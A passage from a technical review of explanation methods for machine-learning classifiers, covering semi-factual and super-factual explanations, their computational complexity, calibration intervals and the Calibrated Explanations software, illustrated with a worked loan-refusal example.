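A genetic algorithm carries out the search by repeatedly combining and altering candidate solutions, here for 100 generations. Aryal and Keane tested ISF on five data sets with about 38,000 queries, comparing it with the best result from the eight older methods for each query. ISF produced the seesaw pattern more often on all five data sets, and almost always on four of them. This was expected because only ISF searches for that pattern. The second comparison, which uses general measures of quality, is more informative. ISF changed fewer features on every data set, and its semi-factuals lay more firmly within the original class. On most data sets they were also farther from the original and more plausible. The method becomes slow when there are many features.

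A feature can keep a decision from changing even if its contribution doesn't rise as another feature's falls. If our applicant's income rises by $4,000, income contributes less to the refusal, but the $20,000 debt adds exactly as much to the log-odds as before. The debt still matters, because after this raise the applicant would get the loan with $100 less debt. Kendall's tau also measures how steadily a contribution rises, not how much, so ISF could select a feature with a tiny but steady increase over one with a larger, less regular increase.

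Two user studies followed, each with 15 people who judged 32 loan decisions, half of them refusals. For each decision, they chose the more useful of two explanations:

| Comparison | Loan accepted | Loan refused |
|---|---|---|
| With the hidden feature, rather than without | 69% | 80% |
| ISF's "good" semi-factual, rather than its "bad" one | 69% | 81% |

In the first study, people clearly preferred to hear a reason. The preference was stronger for refusals, where mentioning a low credit score at least suggests what to work on, while "even if you had asked for $10,000" does not. However, the version with the hidden feature was also longer and more informative. The study had no third version that named some other feature, so we can't tell whether people valued the feature ISF found or would have welcomed any plausible reason.

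The second study didn't mention hidden features. The "good" semi-factuals had a stronger seesaw pattern, but they also changed the key feature more. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may "know" that another factor is at work. A simpler explanation is that people preferred bigger changes, since it is more useful to hear that you could have borrowed $65,000 than $30,000. Both studies measured which explanation people preferred, but neither tested whether they understood the model better afterwards.

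### How hard it is to find the best one

As with counterfactuals, most methods don't guarantee that the semi-factual they return is the best. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2025) study how hard it is to find the best one in *Even-if Explanations*. They consider models whose features all have yes-or-no values and measure distance by the number of changed features. For counterfactuals, they ask whether changing at most *k* features can reverse the decision, and for semi-factuals, whether changing at least *k* features can leave it the same.

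Their example is a model that hires everyone except people who want both a part-time job and a salary of $5,000 a month or more. It computes

score = 1 − 2·(part-time) + 2·(salary below $5,000)

and hires anyone with a score of at least zero. Working on site or remotely has no effect. One applicant wants a full-time job on site for less than $5,000, which gives a score of 3. To find the largest change that still gets this person hired, we change the least costly features first. Switching to remote work costs nothing, and asking for a higher salary lowers the score to 1. Switching to part-time work as well would lower it to −1, so the answer is two changes.

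The same shortcut works for any perceptron, a model that adds up weighted yes-or-no features and applies a threshold. A logistic-regression scorecard with such features is a perceptron. Several semi-factuals can be equally large. For example, this applicant could also have asked for remote, part-time work at the lower salary. Alfano and colleagues therefore let people rank the features they would most like to change. For perceptrons and decision diagrams, their algorithms quickly find the semi-factual that best matches this ranking.

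For neural networks with hidden layers, both questions are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The January 2026 survey by Artelt and colleagues collects such results for many kinds of model. It also covers another definition of a semi-factual, the minimum sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the others take. For the job applicant, "full-time" alone is enough, because the model's decision would be to hire them at any salary and in any location.

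| Model | Nearest counterfactual | Largest-change semi-factual | Minimum sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Free binary decision diagram | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Neural network (ReLU) | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, yes-or-no features | NP-complete | Not known | NP-hard |

A free binary decision diagram is a flow chart that tests each feature at most once on any path, and decision trees are a special case. Combining models makes finding the nearest counterfactual harder. The problem takes polynomial time for one perceptron but is NP-complete for a group of them. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones.

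The definition of a semi-factual can determine whether it is practical to compute. For a decision diagram, a program can quickly find the largest change that leaves the decision unchanged, but there is no known fast way to find the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. The guarantee is a stronger claim because it covers every combination of values for the remaining features, whereas the largest change is a single alternative.

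Even an approximately optimal counterfactual can be hard to compute. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual whose score on the objective of Wachter and colleagues is within even an exponentially large factor of the best. This holds for neural networks with just one hidden layer, ensembles of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. There is no equivalent result for semi-factuals yet.

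These results concern the worst case and mostly assume yes-or-no features, so they don't show that a typical search on a real credit model will fail. Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for reasonably good explanations instead of the best ones. For semi-factuals, settling for a reasonably good explanation mainly limits how much the bank can claim. If the search stops at $3,000 more income, the bank can still truthfully say that it would have refused our applicant at that income. But it can say that $4,000 is the largest increase that would still have led to a refusal only if the search is guaranteed to find the largest change.

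## What does a super-factual explanation say, and is it a separate type?

A super-factual explanation describes a change that would have made the original decision more probable. For example, the refused loan applicant could be told, "If you had owed $10,000 more, you would have been even further from getting the loan." The extra debt would raise the probability of refusal from 0.600 to 0.712 and the pay increase needed for acceptance from $4,050 to $9,050. This warning would be useful to an applicant who was planning to buy a car on credit before reapplying.

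An accepted applicant can use a super-factual as advice. Suppose our applicant gets a pay rise of $5,000 and applies again. The probability of refusal is now 0.476, so the bank approves the loan, but it will run the model again before it pays out the money. If the applicant's income fell by more than $950 before then, the bank would refuse the loan. Paying off $3,000 of debt would lower the probability of refusal to 0.439, and the applicant could then lose up to $2,450 of income and still get the loan.

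Such advice usually requires the person to do something. A semi-factual shows an accepted loan applicant how far their finances could slip without losing approval, while a super-factual shows what more they could do to be safe. Working longer hours would make the loan safer, but for a parent who wants more time at home it would have a negative "gain", as Kenny and Huang use the term for S-GEN.

### A word from business history

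Researchers in business history coined the word "superfactual" about twenty years before anyone applied it to machine learning, and they meant something different by it. Charles Booth describes its origin in *Boundary Work in Theory and Practice*, a doctoral thesis that looks back on Booth's own papers. In 2003, Booth, Peter Clark and several colleagues were studying imagined alternatives in the history of companies. Booth had focused on what organisations could have done differently, and Clark on what held them back. The group needed to distinguish "what if" stories from "even if" stories.

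Philosophers and psychologists already called an "even if" sentence a "semifactual", and the group used that word in a paper for a conference in May 2003. At a meeting just before they presented the paper, they adopted Booth's suggestion of "superfactual" instead. Booth explains the new word as a "super semi-factual".

"Even if the firm had bought better machines, it would have closed" is a semifactual statement about one change. A superfactual is a narrative that also explains why the change would have failed, based on the firm's circumstances, such as its suppliers or the skills of the local workforce. Booth quotes the group's later paper, which connects the term to the idea that structural processes "supervene" on what people do. The group seems to mean that circumstances override individual choices.

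That paper, *Project hindsight* (Clark, Booth and colleagues, 2007), presents the superfactual as a third kind of "modal narrative", a story built to explore what is possible, impossible, necessary or contingent. The two common kinds are scenarios and counterfactuals. *Scenarios and counterfactuals as modal narratives* (Booth, Rowlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes a scenario as being about what might yet be and a counterfactual as being about what might have been. A superfactual is about what could not have been otherwise. If we picture history as a branching path, a counterfactual follows a branch that nobody took, while according to a superfactual, all the branches within reach lead to the same place.

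Clark and colleagues wanted such stories because managers who plan a change need to know which moves their situation requires, permits or forbids, and a story about choices alone can make too much seem possible. Their example is Project Hindsight, an invented project set in the English knitwear industry between 1960 and 2000. They imagine that the industry had the benefit of hindsight and argue that it would still have declined, because its managers could not have stopped or reversed the decline. They describe the result as a "retrospective narrative of what could not have happened".

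Booth calls the story intentionally "wildly improbable" and says the knitwear case was only a vehicle for the new kind of narrative. The story is therefore better evidence of what the group meant by "superfactual" than of why the industry declined.

Clark and Thompson, in *Knowledge Places in Late Occidental Capitalism*, give two further thought experiments. The first is that Henry Ford could not have founded a car empire in the English West Midlands, because the necessary organisational knowledge did not exist there. They call this a superfactual "because the alternative world is impossible". The second is that Benetton, the Italian knitwear company, could not have emerged from the English East Midlands, because firms there would first have had to discard a great deal of existing knowledge and many of their business networks. They think both examples cast doubt on claims about reversing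 corporate decline. Such arguments are hard to check because nobody can rerun the history of the Midlands, and the conclusion depends on which alternatives the historian considers.

Clark later developed a separate research programme on superfactuals, to which colleagues and former students contributed. Booth counts among the contributions Giuliano Maielli's 2007 article, which Queen Mary University of London lists as *Counterfactuals, Superfactual and the Problematic Relationship between Business Management and the Past*. The word entered machine learning from that article and *Project hindsight*.

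### From constraints to probabilities

Löfström and colleagues cite both works when they define super-factual explanations in *Ensured*. They first say that such an explanation focuses on the constraints that prevent the counterfactual from happening, which is close to the historians' meaning. They then restate this, using "in other words", as helping to identify "changes that increase the probability of the predicted class". The rest of the paper, including the experiments, uses only this second definition. The introduction credits it to *Project hindsight*, although Clark and colleagues were writing about what was impossible, not the probability of a prediction.

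The phrase "in other words" implies that the two descriptions are equivalent, but they are different kinds of claim. Let p(x) be the probability of refusal for the applicant *x*, *t* the decision threshold, and *A* the set of alternatives that were realistically open to the applicant. For somebody the bank has refused, the two meanings are

older meaning: p(x′) > t, for every x′ in A

newer meaning: p(x′) > p(x), for one particular x′

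In the older sense, a super-factual explanation makes a claim about a whole set of alternatives, while in the newer sense it describes a single alternative. Either can be true without the other. With $5,000 less income, our applicant's probability of refusal rises to 0.712, which satisfies the newer meaning. The older meaning doesn't apply, because the refusal wasn't inevitable. With $4,050 more income, the applicant would have got the loan.

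The applicant whose probability of refusal is 0.953 illustrates the opposite case. Suppose this person could earn at most $10,000 more and pay off at most $20,000 of debt. Doing both would lower the probability only to 0.731, so the bank would refuse them whatever they did within those limits. This is a small example of a superfactual in the historians' sense. But none of the available changes makes refusal more probable, and each is semi-factual in the threshold scheme, so "super semi-factual" describes the whole set fairly well.

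The example also shows that the older meaning depends on a judgement about what could have changed. The loan model would accept anyone with a high enough income, whatever their debt, so the refusal is unavoidable only because of the limits we put on the applicant's income and debt. Whether the knitwear industry's fate counts as unavoidable likewise depends on what Clark and colleagues thought its managers could have done.

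The phrase "in other words" is partly defensible, because a change that raises the probability of refusal can also put a reversal out of reach. Suppose our refused applicant can't reduce their debt and could earn at most $8,000 more. That would be enough now, because they need only $4,050 more. If they borrowed another $10,000, they would need $9,050 more, which they couldn't earn, so they couldn't get the loan. The extra debt would then be the kind of constraint the historians had in mind.

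However, this connection can fail when features interact. Imagine another lender whose model treats self-employed people as riskier but gives their income twice as much weight. If *a* is again the change in income in thousands of dollars, the log-odds of refusal for one applicant might be

0.405 − 0.10a as an employee

0.605 − 0.20a as a self-employed person

Becoming self-employed would raise the applicant's probability of refusal from 0.600 to 0.647, so the change is super-factual. But it would also make the counterfactual easier to reach, because the pay rise needed for acceptance would fall from $4,050 to $3,025.

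XAI already has a closer match for the historians' idea in the minimum sufficient reason, the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. If a bank refused everybody with a recent bankruptcy, the bankruptcy would be a sufficient reason for refusal. The bank could then say, "even if you had earned a million dollars and owed nothing, we would have refused you because of the bankruptcy." This explanation identifies what would have kept the decision the same even if other facts had changed, as a superfactual narrative is meant to do, whereas a super-factual alternative identifies only a further change that would have made refusal more probable.

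The difference also affects how much computation is needed. The bank can check that one alternative raises the probability by running its model once, but to show that no permitted alternative reverses the decision, it has to rule out all of them. In the loan model it can do this by testing the best case, as we did with $10,000 more income and $20,000 less debt, but there is no such shortcut for neural networks in general.

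### Whether the newer meaning needs a type of its own

Even if super-factuals have drifted from their origin, a separate name could still be useful. An alternative that leaves the decision unchanged may move the applicant towards the threshold or away from it, and a list that mixes the two under a heading such as "You would still have been refused" is confusing. The problem is common, since super-factuals made up about half of all the alternatives in the housing experiment of Löfström and colleagues.

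Unlike the other types, super-factuals also show how an accepted applicant could make the loan approval more secure. In the invented loan model this is easy to guess, because if a lower income makes approval less secure, a higher one must do the opposite.

Applicants can't always guess super-factuals from counterfactuals and semi-factuals. Suppose a refused applicant has three credit cards, and the lender's model treats three as the least risky number. Any change in the number of cards would then make refusal more probable. No counterfactual or semi-factual could change the number of cards alone, so an applicant who saw only those types might get no warning against cancelling cards or applying for new ones.

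The first objection is that a super-factual can't be recognised without a probability. If a bank discloses only its decision, the answer is "refuse" whether the applicant's income is $2,000 higher or $5,000 lower, so the applicant can't tell the super-factual from other changes that leave the decision the same.

Most researchers who write about semi-factuals would also count every super-factual as a semi-factual, because they define semi-factuals more broadly. Artelt and colleagues, for example, describe semi-factuals as changes that "do not alter the outcome", though they add that there is no universally accepted way to formalise them. Löfström and colleagues come close to agreeing, since their diagram puts semi-factuals and super-factuals side by side under the heading "same prediction".

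Direction does matter, however, for Aryal and Keane's "informative" semi-factuals, in which the key feature must contribute less to the prediction than it did before. If our applicant's income falls by $5,000, income contributes more to the refusal, so the alternative fails this test. In the loan model, a change in a single feature can pass only if it makes refusal less probable, which excludes every single-feature super-factual. Aryal and Keane thus make much the same distinction as Löfström and colleagues, but they discard the alternatives that *Ensured* calls super-factuals.

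Another objection is that super-factuals do not need their own method. The bank can use the 2017 search of Wachter and colleagues with the target probability of refusal set to 0.70. With a λ of 10,000 and only income free to change, the search returns a super-factual in which income is $4,310 lower.

Löfström and colleagues reverse the direction even more simply. They rank alternatives with a weight *w* that runs from −1 to 1. If P is the probability of the originally predicted class, the score at the two ends of the scale is

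score = P, when w = 1

score = −P, when w = −1

(Weights between the two ends also account for how uncertain the probability is.) Changing the sign of *w* is therefore enough to switch from the alternatives that most strengthen the prediction to those that most weaken it. In one example, Löfström and colleagues set *w* to 1 for a wine with many alternatives and kept the ten with the highest scores. Four of these involved lowering the wine's chlorides from 0.06 to below 0.04.

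However, this objection would also make semi-factuals and counterfactuals a single type, which nobody accepts. The same 2017 search produced both for our applicant, semi-factuals with a target of 0.5 and a counterfactual with a target of 0.49. The types differ in what the applicant learns, and one program can produce several of them.

A weakness of super-factuals is that the search for one has no natural stopping point. A search for a counterfactual can stop just past the threshold, and a search for a semi-factual just short of it. For a super-factual, losing one dollar of income is enough, and the threshold sets no upper limit. Somebody therefore has to choose a target, such as 0.70, or a number of alternatives, such as ten. Two banks with the same model and threshold could give an applicant quite different super-factuals that are both valid.

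The direction of a change seems worth reporting, but that alone doesn't require a fourth type. If a bank prints the new probability beside each change, the applicant can already see that 0.712 is higher than 0.600. The name is more useful for filtering. Someone with dozens of alternatives on the screen can ask the Calibrated Explanations software for only the super-factuals, which would be convenient for a doctor or loan officer who wants only warnings. The label "same decision, more probable" would work as well and would avoid confusion with what Clark and Booth meant.

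No machine-learning research from 2025 or 2026 appears to use or test super-factual explanations, apart from work by the group that introduced them. Löfström and colleagues' *Ensured* counts super-factuals and shows how to filter and rank them, but does not test them on users. It is still unknown whether a refused applicant would put off buying a car after reading that another $10,000 of debt would make refusal more probable.

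## What happens to the types when the probability is itself uncertain?

So far the loan model has given each applicant one exact probability, but the bank can also be uncertain about that probability. Even if the bank knew that its officers refuse exactly 60 in every 100 applicants like ours, it couldn't tell which 60. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data would not remove it. The bank might also have seen too few similar applicants to know whether the right figure is 60, 52 or 72. More data or a better model could reduce this second kind, called epistemic uncertainty.

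Löfström and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the width of the interval between a lower and an upper bound on the probability. If the interval contains the decision threshold, the alternative's type is also uncertain.

### Two probabilities for one applicant

The intervals in Calibrated Explanations come from Venn-Abers calibration, which Vovk and Petej published in 2014. This method uses the model's score for the applicant, here 0.60, and a set of calibration cases whose outcomes the bank already knows. Isotonic regression turns the scores into probabilities by fitting the known outcomes as closely as possible without letting the probability fall as the score rises. Where the outcomes are out of order, for example because officers accepted somebody with a higher score than two people they refused, it pools the neighbouring cases and gives each one the group's average outcome.

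Our applicant has no outcome yet, so the method tries both. It adds the applicant to the calibration cases as an acceptance and fits the probabilities, then does the same with the applicant as a refusal. With seven calibration cases, the result could be:

| Score | Outcome | Probability if our applicant counts as accepted | Probability if our applicant counts as refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Accepted | 0 | 0 |
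| 0.40 | Accepted | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Refused | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | Refused | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | Our applicant | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | Accepted | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | Refused | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | Refused | 1 | 1 |

The middle group has four members, including our applicant. Two of the four are refusals if we count our applicant as accepted, and three if we count them as refused, so the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

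More calibration cases make the interval narrower. If the applicant joins the same group of *n* calibration cases in both fits, and *k* of those cases are refusals, the interval runs from k/(n + 1) to (k + 1)/(n + 1). Its width is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.25 for three cases and 0.05 for nineteen.

To get a single estimate, the method combines the two bounds:

p = upper / (1 − lower + upper)

For our applicant, the combined estimate is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60, while the plain mean of the bounds is 0.625. The combined estimate is always at least as close to one half as the mean, and the difference between them grows with the width of the interval. According to Löfström and colleagues, combining the bounds this way minimises log-loss.

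### What the bounds guarantee

If the bank waited until it knew every applicant's outcome, then picked the lower bound for everyone it accepted and the upper bound for everyone it refused, the chosen probabilities would be perfectly calibrated. One of the two bounds is always the right one, but nobody can know which in advance. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) describes the output as "guaranteed to contain a calibrated prediction" and adds that a single, precisely calibrated prediction is generally impossible to produce in practice.

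This guarantee is easy to overstate because calibration concerns groups, not individuals. Manokhin and Grønhaug write that the interval is guaranteed to contain the "true probability", and Löfström and colleagues use similar words. Suppose half of the applicants with a score of 0.60 are self-employed, and the officers refuse 90% of these and 30% of the rest. With thousands of calibration cases, everyone with this score would get a narrow, well-calibrated interval around 0.60, but each applicant's own chance of refusal would be either 90% or 30%, far outside it.

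The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new applicant and the calibration cases could have come from the same pool in any order. The assumption fails if the officers become stricter after the bank collects its calibration cases. It also does not strictly hold for alternatives, because the program made up the applicant with $6,000 more income rather than drawing one from the pool. Calibrated Explanations' *Calibrated interval semantics* warns against presenting the intervals in explanations as formal guarantees for individual features.

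For regression, the intervals come from the distribution of possible values described earlier, which a conformal predictive system produces. With 99 past errors, the fifth-lowest and fifth-highest house prices in this distribution form an interval that should contain the real price about 90% of the time. This interval is for the price itself, so it includes both the ordinary variation between similar houses and the uncertainty in the model. If the lender asks only for the probability that the price is below some value, the software applies Venn-Abers calibration to that probability, which gives a probability interval like the bank's.

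In the simplest version, the system adds the same errors to every prediction, so all houses get price intervals of the same width. No change to a house could then make its interval narrower. The software can avoid this by scaling the errors according to how hard each house's price is to predict.

### When the interval contains the threshold

Suppose the bank now uses a larger set of calibration cases and gets these intervals:

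| Change in income | Estimated probability of refusal | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.520 to 0.720 | 0.20 |
| $6,000 more | 0.461 | 0.380 to 0.530 | 0.15 |
| $2,000 more | 0.551 | 0.470 to 0.650 | 0.18 |
| $5,000 less | 0.712 | 0.683 to 0.783 | 0.10 |
| $9,800 less | 0.800 | 0.752 to 0.992 | 0.24 |

With $6,000 more income, the estimate is 0.461 (it was 0.451 before this calibration). The applicant would get the loan at 0.461, which would make the alternative counterfactual, but the bank would still refuse at the upper bound of 0.530. If the bank told the applicant "with $6,000 more, you would have got the loan", it would be claiming more than its data support.

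Löfström and colleagues call an alternative whose interval contains 0.5 a "potential" explanation, of which there are three kinds:

- A counter-potential alternative probably reverses the decision, because its estimate is on the other side of 0.5. The $6,000 rise is an example.
- A semi-potential alternative probably leaves the decision as it is but brings it closer to reversal, like the $2,000 rise.
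- A super-potential alternative probably makes the original decision more secure, although its interval still reaches across 0.5.

The paper is inconsistent about whether these categories overlap. It first describes every alternative whose interval contains 0.5 as both counter-potential and semi-potential, which makes sense because such an interval has one bound on each side of the threshold. But its tables count each alternative under only one category. Its explanation of "potential" also supports this narrower usage, since it refers to the side of 0.5 on which the estimate falls.

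Super-potential alternatives can exist only when the original probability is fairly low. The alternative's interval must begin below 0.5 and can't extend above 1, so its combined estimate must be below 1 / (1 − 0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. The alternative must also have a higher estimate than the original prediction, so the original estimate must be below the same limit. If the estimate were the plain mean of the bounds, the limit would be (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. For a bank that refuses above a different threshold *t*, the limit for the combined estimate is 1 / (2 − t), which is about 0.74 at a threshold of 0.65.

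With two classes, a further restriction applies that the paper doesn't mention. A higher score never lowers either Venn-Abers bound, so an alternative that makes refusal more probable has a lower bound at least as high as the original. A single alternative can therefore be super-potential only if the original interval already contains 0.5. Our applicant's interval begins at 0.520, which rules out super-potentials. With fewer calibration cases, the interval might have been 0.460 to 0.810, which also gives an estimate of 0.600. An extra $1,700 of debt could then have led to an estimate of 0.620 with an interval from 0.487 to 0.837, which would be super-potential.

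### Ensured explanations and how to rank them

Löfström and colleagues call an alternative "ensured" if its interval is narrower than the original. Our applicant's interval is 0.20 wide, so every alternative in the table is ensured except the $9,800 drop in income. An ensured alternative can be of any type. The $6,000 rise is both ensured and counter-potential, so the bank is somewhat surer of the probability after the change but still unsure of the decision.

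The ranking score from the previous section also takes width into account when the weight *w* lies between −1 and 1. If P is again the probability of the originally predicted class and U the width of the interval, Löfström and colleagues define the full score as

score = (1 − |w|)(1 − U) + |w|P, when w ≥ 0

score = (1 − |w|)(1 − U) − |w|P, when w < 0

With a weight of 0, the ranking depends only on interval width. At the recommended weight of 0.5, the $5,000 drop in income scores 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.712 = 0.806. The $9,800 drop has a higher probability of refusal but a much wider interval, so it scores 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.800 = 0.780. With a weight of 1, the $9,800 drop ranks higher.

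For a refused applicant, the recommended weight gives higher scores to changes that would make the refusal more certain. An applicant who wants the loan needs a negative weight. At −0.5, the $6,000 rise scores highest of the four. The formula also leaves out the size and difficulty of a change. At a weight of 0.5, one percentage point of probability counts as much as one point of width, although nothing in the bank's or the applicant's situation makes the two equivalent.

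A high score doesn't guarantee a narrower interval either. For one house in the Californian data, Löfström and colleagues ranked the alternatives with a weight of 0.5 and kept the best five. The highest-ranked raised the probability greatly but made the interval slightly wider, so they did not count as ensured.

The software now has a Pareto filter option, which needs no weight. It drops an alternative if others have narrower intervals at both a lower and a higher probability. In the table, it removes only the $2,000 rise, because the $6,000 rise has a narrower interval at a lower probability and the $5,000 drop has a narrower interval at a higher one.

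### How many alternatives are uncertain

The wine and housing experiments in *Ensured* also show how often alternatives are uncertain. The wine data contain 4,898 wines with 11 features each, and the housing data 20,640 records. Löfström and colleagues repeatedly drew new training and calibration sets at random, and ran each experiment with 100 calibration cases as well as with the 500 behind the counts given earlier. When they changed one feature at a time, the average numbers per instance were:

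| Data and calibration cases | Counterfactual | Counter-potential | Semi-factual | Semi-potential | Super-factual | Super-potential | Ensured (any type) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 100 | 1.17 | 0.35 | 8.40 | 0.21 | 2.90 | 0 | 4.67 |
| Wine, 500 | 1.98 | 0.12 | 9.47 | 0.14 | 3.52 | 0 | 6.39 |
| Housing, 100 | 1.03 | 1.97 | 8.80 | 1.88 | 12.33 | 0.48 | 12.41 |
| Housing, 500 | 1.70 | 0.33 | 10.95 | 0.44 | 14.93 | 0.03 | 16.68 |

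With 100 calibration cases, about 16% of the housing alternatives had an interval containing 0.5, compared with about 3% with 500 cases. The effect was strongest among alternatives that appeared to reverse the decision, where about two thirds were only counter-potential with 100 cases and about one in six with 500. A lender with only 100 calibration cases would therefore often be overconfident if it called such alternatives counterfactual without checking their intervals.

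The wine data had fewer uncertain alternatives, 4% with 100 cases and 2% with 500, and no super-potentials. This fits the generally narrow intervals for wines, many below 0.10, whereas some houses had intervals of 0.20 or more.

Löfström and colleagues also tried changing several features together. With 500 calibration cases, this raised the average number of alternatives from 15 to 39 for wine and from 28 to 74 for housing. The number of clear counterfactuals rose by a larger factor, from 1.98 to 8.94 for wine and from 1.70 to 11.55 for housing, so someone who sees only single-feature changes would miss most of the ways to reverse a prediction.

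Ensured alternatives made up 42% of the single-feature alternatives for wine and 59% for housing with 500 cases. An alternative is ensured if its interval is narrower than the instance's own, so one with a width of 0.35 is ensured if the original width was 0.40, while one with a width of 0.06 is not if the original was 0.05.

The counts are little evidence of whether the labels are right. To check a counterfactual label, we would need to know the outcome for a house that differs in just the way described, and there is usually no such house. More calibration cases make fewer alternatives uncertain, which is expected because the method produces narrower intervals when the groups are larger. The totals may also differ because the software skips alternatives with exactly the same interval as the original, and these are probably more common when there are few calibration cases.

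### How the software assigns the types

The current code, in Calibrated Explanations' *Source code for calibrated_explanations.explanations.explanation*, follows the paper's tables and gives an uncertain alternative at most one type, based on its estimate. The filters for the three types include uncertain alternatives unless the user excludes them, according to Calibrated Explanations' documentation page *calibrated_explanations.explanations.AlternativeExplanation*. For our applicant, the counterfactual filter would therefore return the $6,000 rise by default, alongside any clear counterfactuals. If the user excludes uncertain alternatives, no filter returns it.

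In the October 2024 release notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an "ensured" alternative had to have a narrower interval than the original, but the current code also keeps alternatives with intervals of equal width.

The code fixes the boundary at 0.5, which can produce wrong labels for anyone with a different threshold. A bank that refuses above 0.40 would still refuse an applicant at 0.461, but the software would label that alternative counterfactual. A similar problem arises with three or more classes, where the predicted class can have a probability below 0.5. For the applicant with probabilities of 0.45 for refusal, 0.35 for review and 0.20 for acceptance, the code as written would treat 0.45 as a prediction *against* refusal, so the super-factual filter would keep the changes that make refusal less probable.

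In plain regression, the code's semi-factual filter keeps alternatives close to the original, meaning that each interval contains the other's prediction, whereas the documentation says it keeps lower predictions. A house with a slightly higher predicted price can therefore be both semi-factual and super-factual. The code also classifies all these alternatives as uncertain, so a user who excludes uncertain alternatives will get no semi-factuals.

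*Ensured* does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Calibrated Explanations' *Citing calibrated-explanations*, which dates the software to May 2026, still lists *Ensured* as a preprint, although the group's regression paper came out in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2025. A follow-up conference abstract, *Explanation Types Revisited* (2026), applies the scheme to 49 data sets covering two-class, multi-class and regression problems. It presents the scheme as a way to classify and select alternatives from any existing method, rather than to generate them.

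### Whether width measures what the model doesn't know

Venn-Abers calibration uses only an applicant's score, so the width of the interval doesn't reflect how unusual the applicant is. An imaginary applicant with $1,000,000 more income and $2,000,000 more debt than ours would have the same score of 0.60, because the two effects cancel out in the loan model. They would also get the same interval, 0.520 to 0.720, even though the bank may never have seen anyone like them and should be much less sure of the probability. A narrow interval shows that the bank has many calibration cases with similar *scores*, but the applicants themselves may be very different.

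Calibrated Explanations' optional *Guarded explanations* mode compares altered instances with the calibration cases and removes changes that look implausible. It checks only one or two typical values from each range, so a range that passes can still contain implausible values. It also doesn't test whether the original instance is unusual, so users have to check that separately.

A model trained on different data would have given the applicant a different score. The width of the Venn-Abers interval leaves out this other source of epistemic uncertainty, because the calibration takes the score as given. The models in Duell and Fan's research on robust counterfactuals represent it directly, with a distribution over their parameters.

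The interval's width also depends on which calibration cases the bank groups together. *Conditional Calibrated Explanations* (2024), by Helena and Tuwe Löfström, calibrates separately within categories based on potentially biased attributes, such as gender, and the uncertainty rose significantly. Splitting the calibration cases leaves fewer in each category, which widens the intervals even though neither the model nor the person has changed.

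The maximum width of the interval also shrinks near 0 and 1. For a combined estimate *p* of at least one half, the width can't exceed (1 − p)/p, which is 0.67 at our applicant's 0.60, 0.25 at 0.80 and about 0.05 at 0.95. Any change that pushes a prediction close to certainty will therefore tend to be ensured, regardless of how much the bank knows about such applicants. When the ranking favours both a high probability and a narrow interval, it partly counts the same thing twice.

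For regression, *ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Ensured*, argues that the width of a prediction interval alone doesn't show how much of the uncertainty better-matched calibration cases would reduce. The method starts with all the calibration cases and gradually gives less weight to groups that have little in common with the instance. The amount by which the interval shrinks is the part of its width that came from unsuitable calibration cases.

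RC Trust's *when calibration makes uncertainty look larger* (2026) summarises an example in which the instance was a fairly new and valuable used car with low mileage. Much older cars with high mileage had widened its interval. When the method gave these cars less weight, the width fell by 6.4%, from about $4,855 to $4,545, so the original width had slightly overstated the uncertainty about this car. The narrower interval is only a diagnosis because it lacks the original's coverage guarantee. Yapicioglu and colleagues do not claim to separate true epistemic from true aleatoric uncertainty.

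The width is still a reasonable warning that the bank has few calibration cases with similar scores, and a wide interval around the threshold is a good reason to say "probably". The playbook for the Calibrated Explanations software suggests maximum widths of 0.05 to 0.10 for medical diagnosis and 0.10 to 0.15 for financial decisions. These limits are rules of thumb with no experiments behind them, and our applicant's interval of 0.20 exceeds both. If too few alternatives meet the limit, the playbook recommends collecting more calibration data, relaxing the limit or accepting the uncertainty. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) is stricter and uses epistemic uncertainty as a reason to reject an explanation altogether.

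### A more certain prediction about somebody else

In the wine example from the previous section, the narrower interval belongs to a different wine, one with lower chlorides. The model remains just as uncertain about the original wine, whose chlorides are 0.06. Löfström and colleagues nevertheless say that ensured explanations show how to reduce the uncertainty of a prediction, and they conclude that lowering the chlorides is how to "ensure" this one.

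This matters less when the person can make the change. If our applicant's income rises by $6,000, the bank will assess them again at the new income, and its interval will be somewhat narrower. Someone choosing between two plans might sensibly prefer the one with the more certain result.

In diagnosis, the difference is more serious. Löfström and colleagues motivate ensured explanations with the example of a doctor who is using a model to decide whether a patient has cancer and needs to know how to reduce the uncertainty. The doctor learns nothing more about this patient from an explanation such as "if the patient were ten years younger, the prediction would be more certain", and needs another test or a model with better data. An alternative could at best help indirectly. If the doctor suspected that a measurement was wrong, knowing that a different value would change the prediction would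 be a reason to measure again.

In the experiments, increasing the number of calibration cases from 100 to 500 reduced epistemic uncertainty without any hypothetical changes to the houses.

Before *Ensured*, a method called CLUE already searched for a similar input about which the model would be more certain, although *Ensured* states that its authors knew of no existing method that offered guidance on which changes might make a prediction more certain. *Explanation Types Revisited* now includes CLUE and several related methods in its comparison, and distinguishes methods that only report uncertainty from those that allow its "controlled reduction". Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) connect counterfactuals and uncertainty more closely. They express the usual requirements for a good counterfactual in terms of uncertainty, and build one method that uses only uncertainty estimates and another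 that also uses distance. Such methods treat a more certain alternative as a better counterfactual, without needing to claim that it reduces the uncertainty about the original person.

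## Do people reason in these ways, and do the explanations help them?

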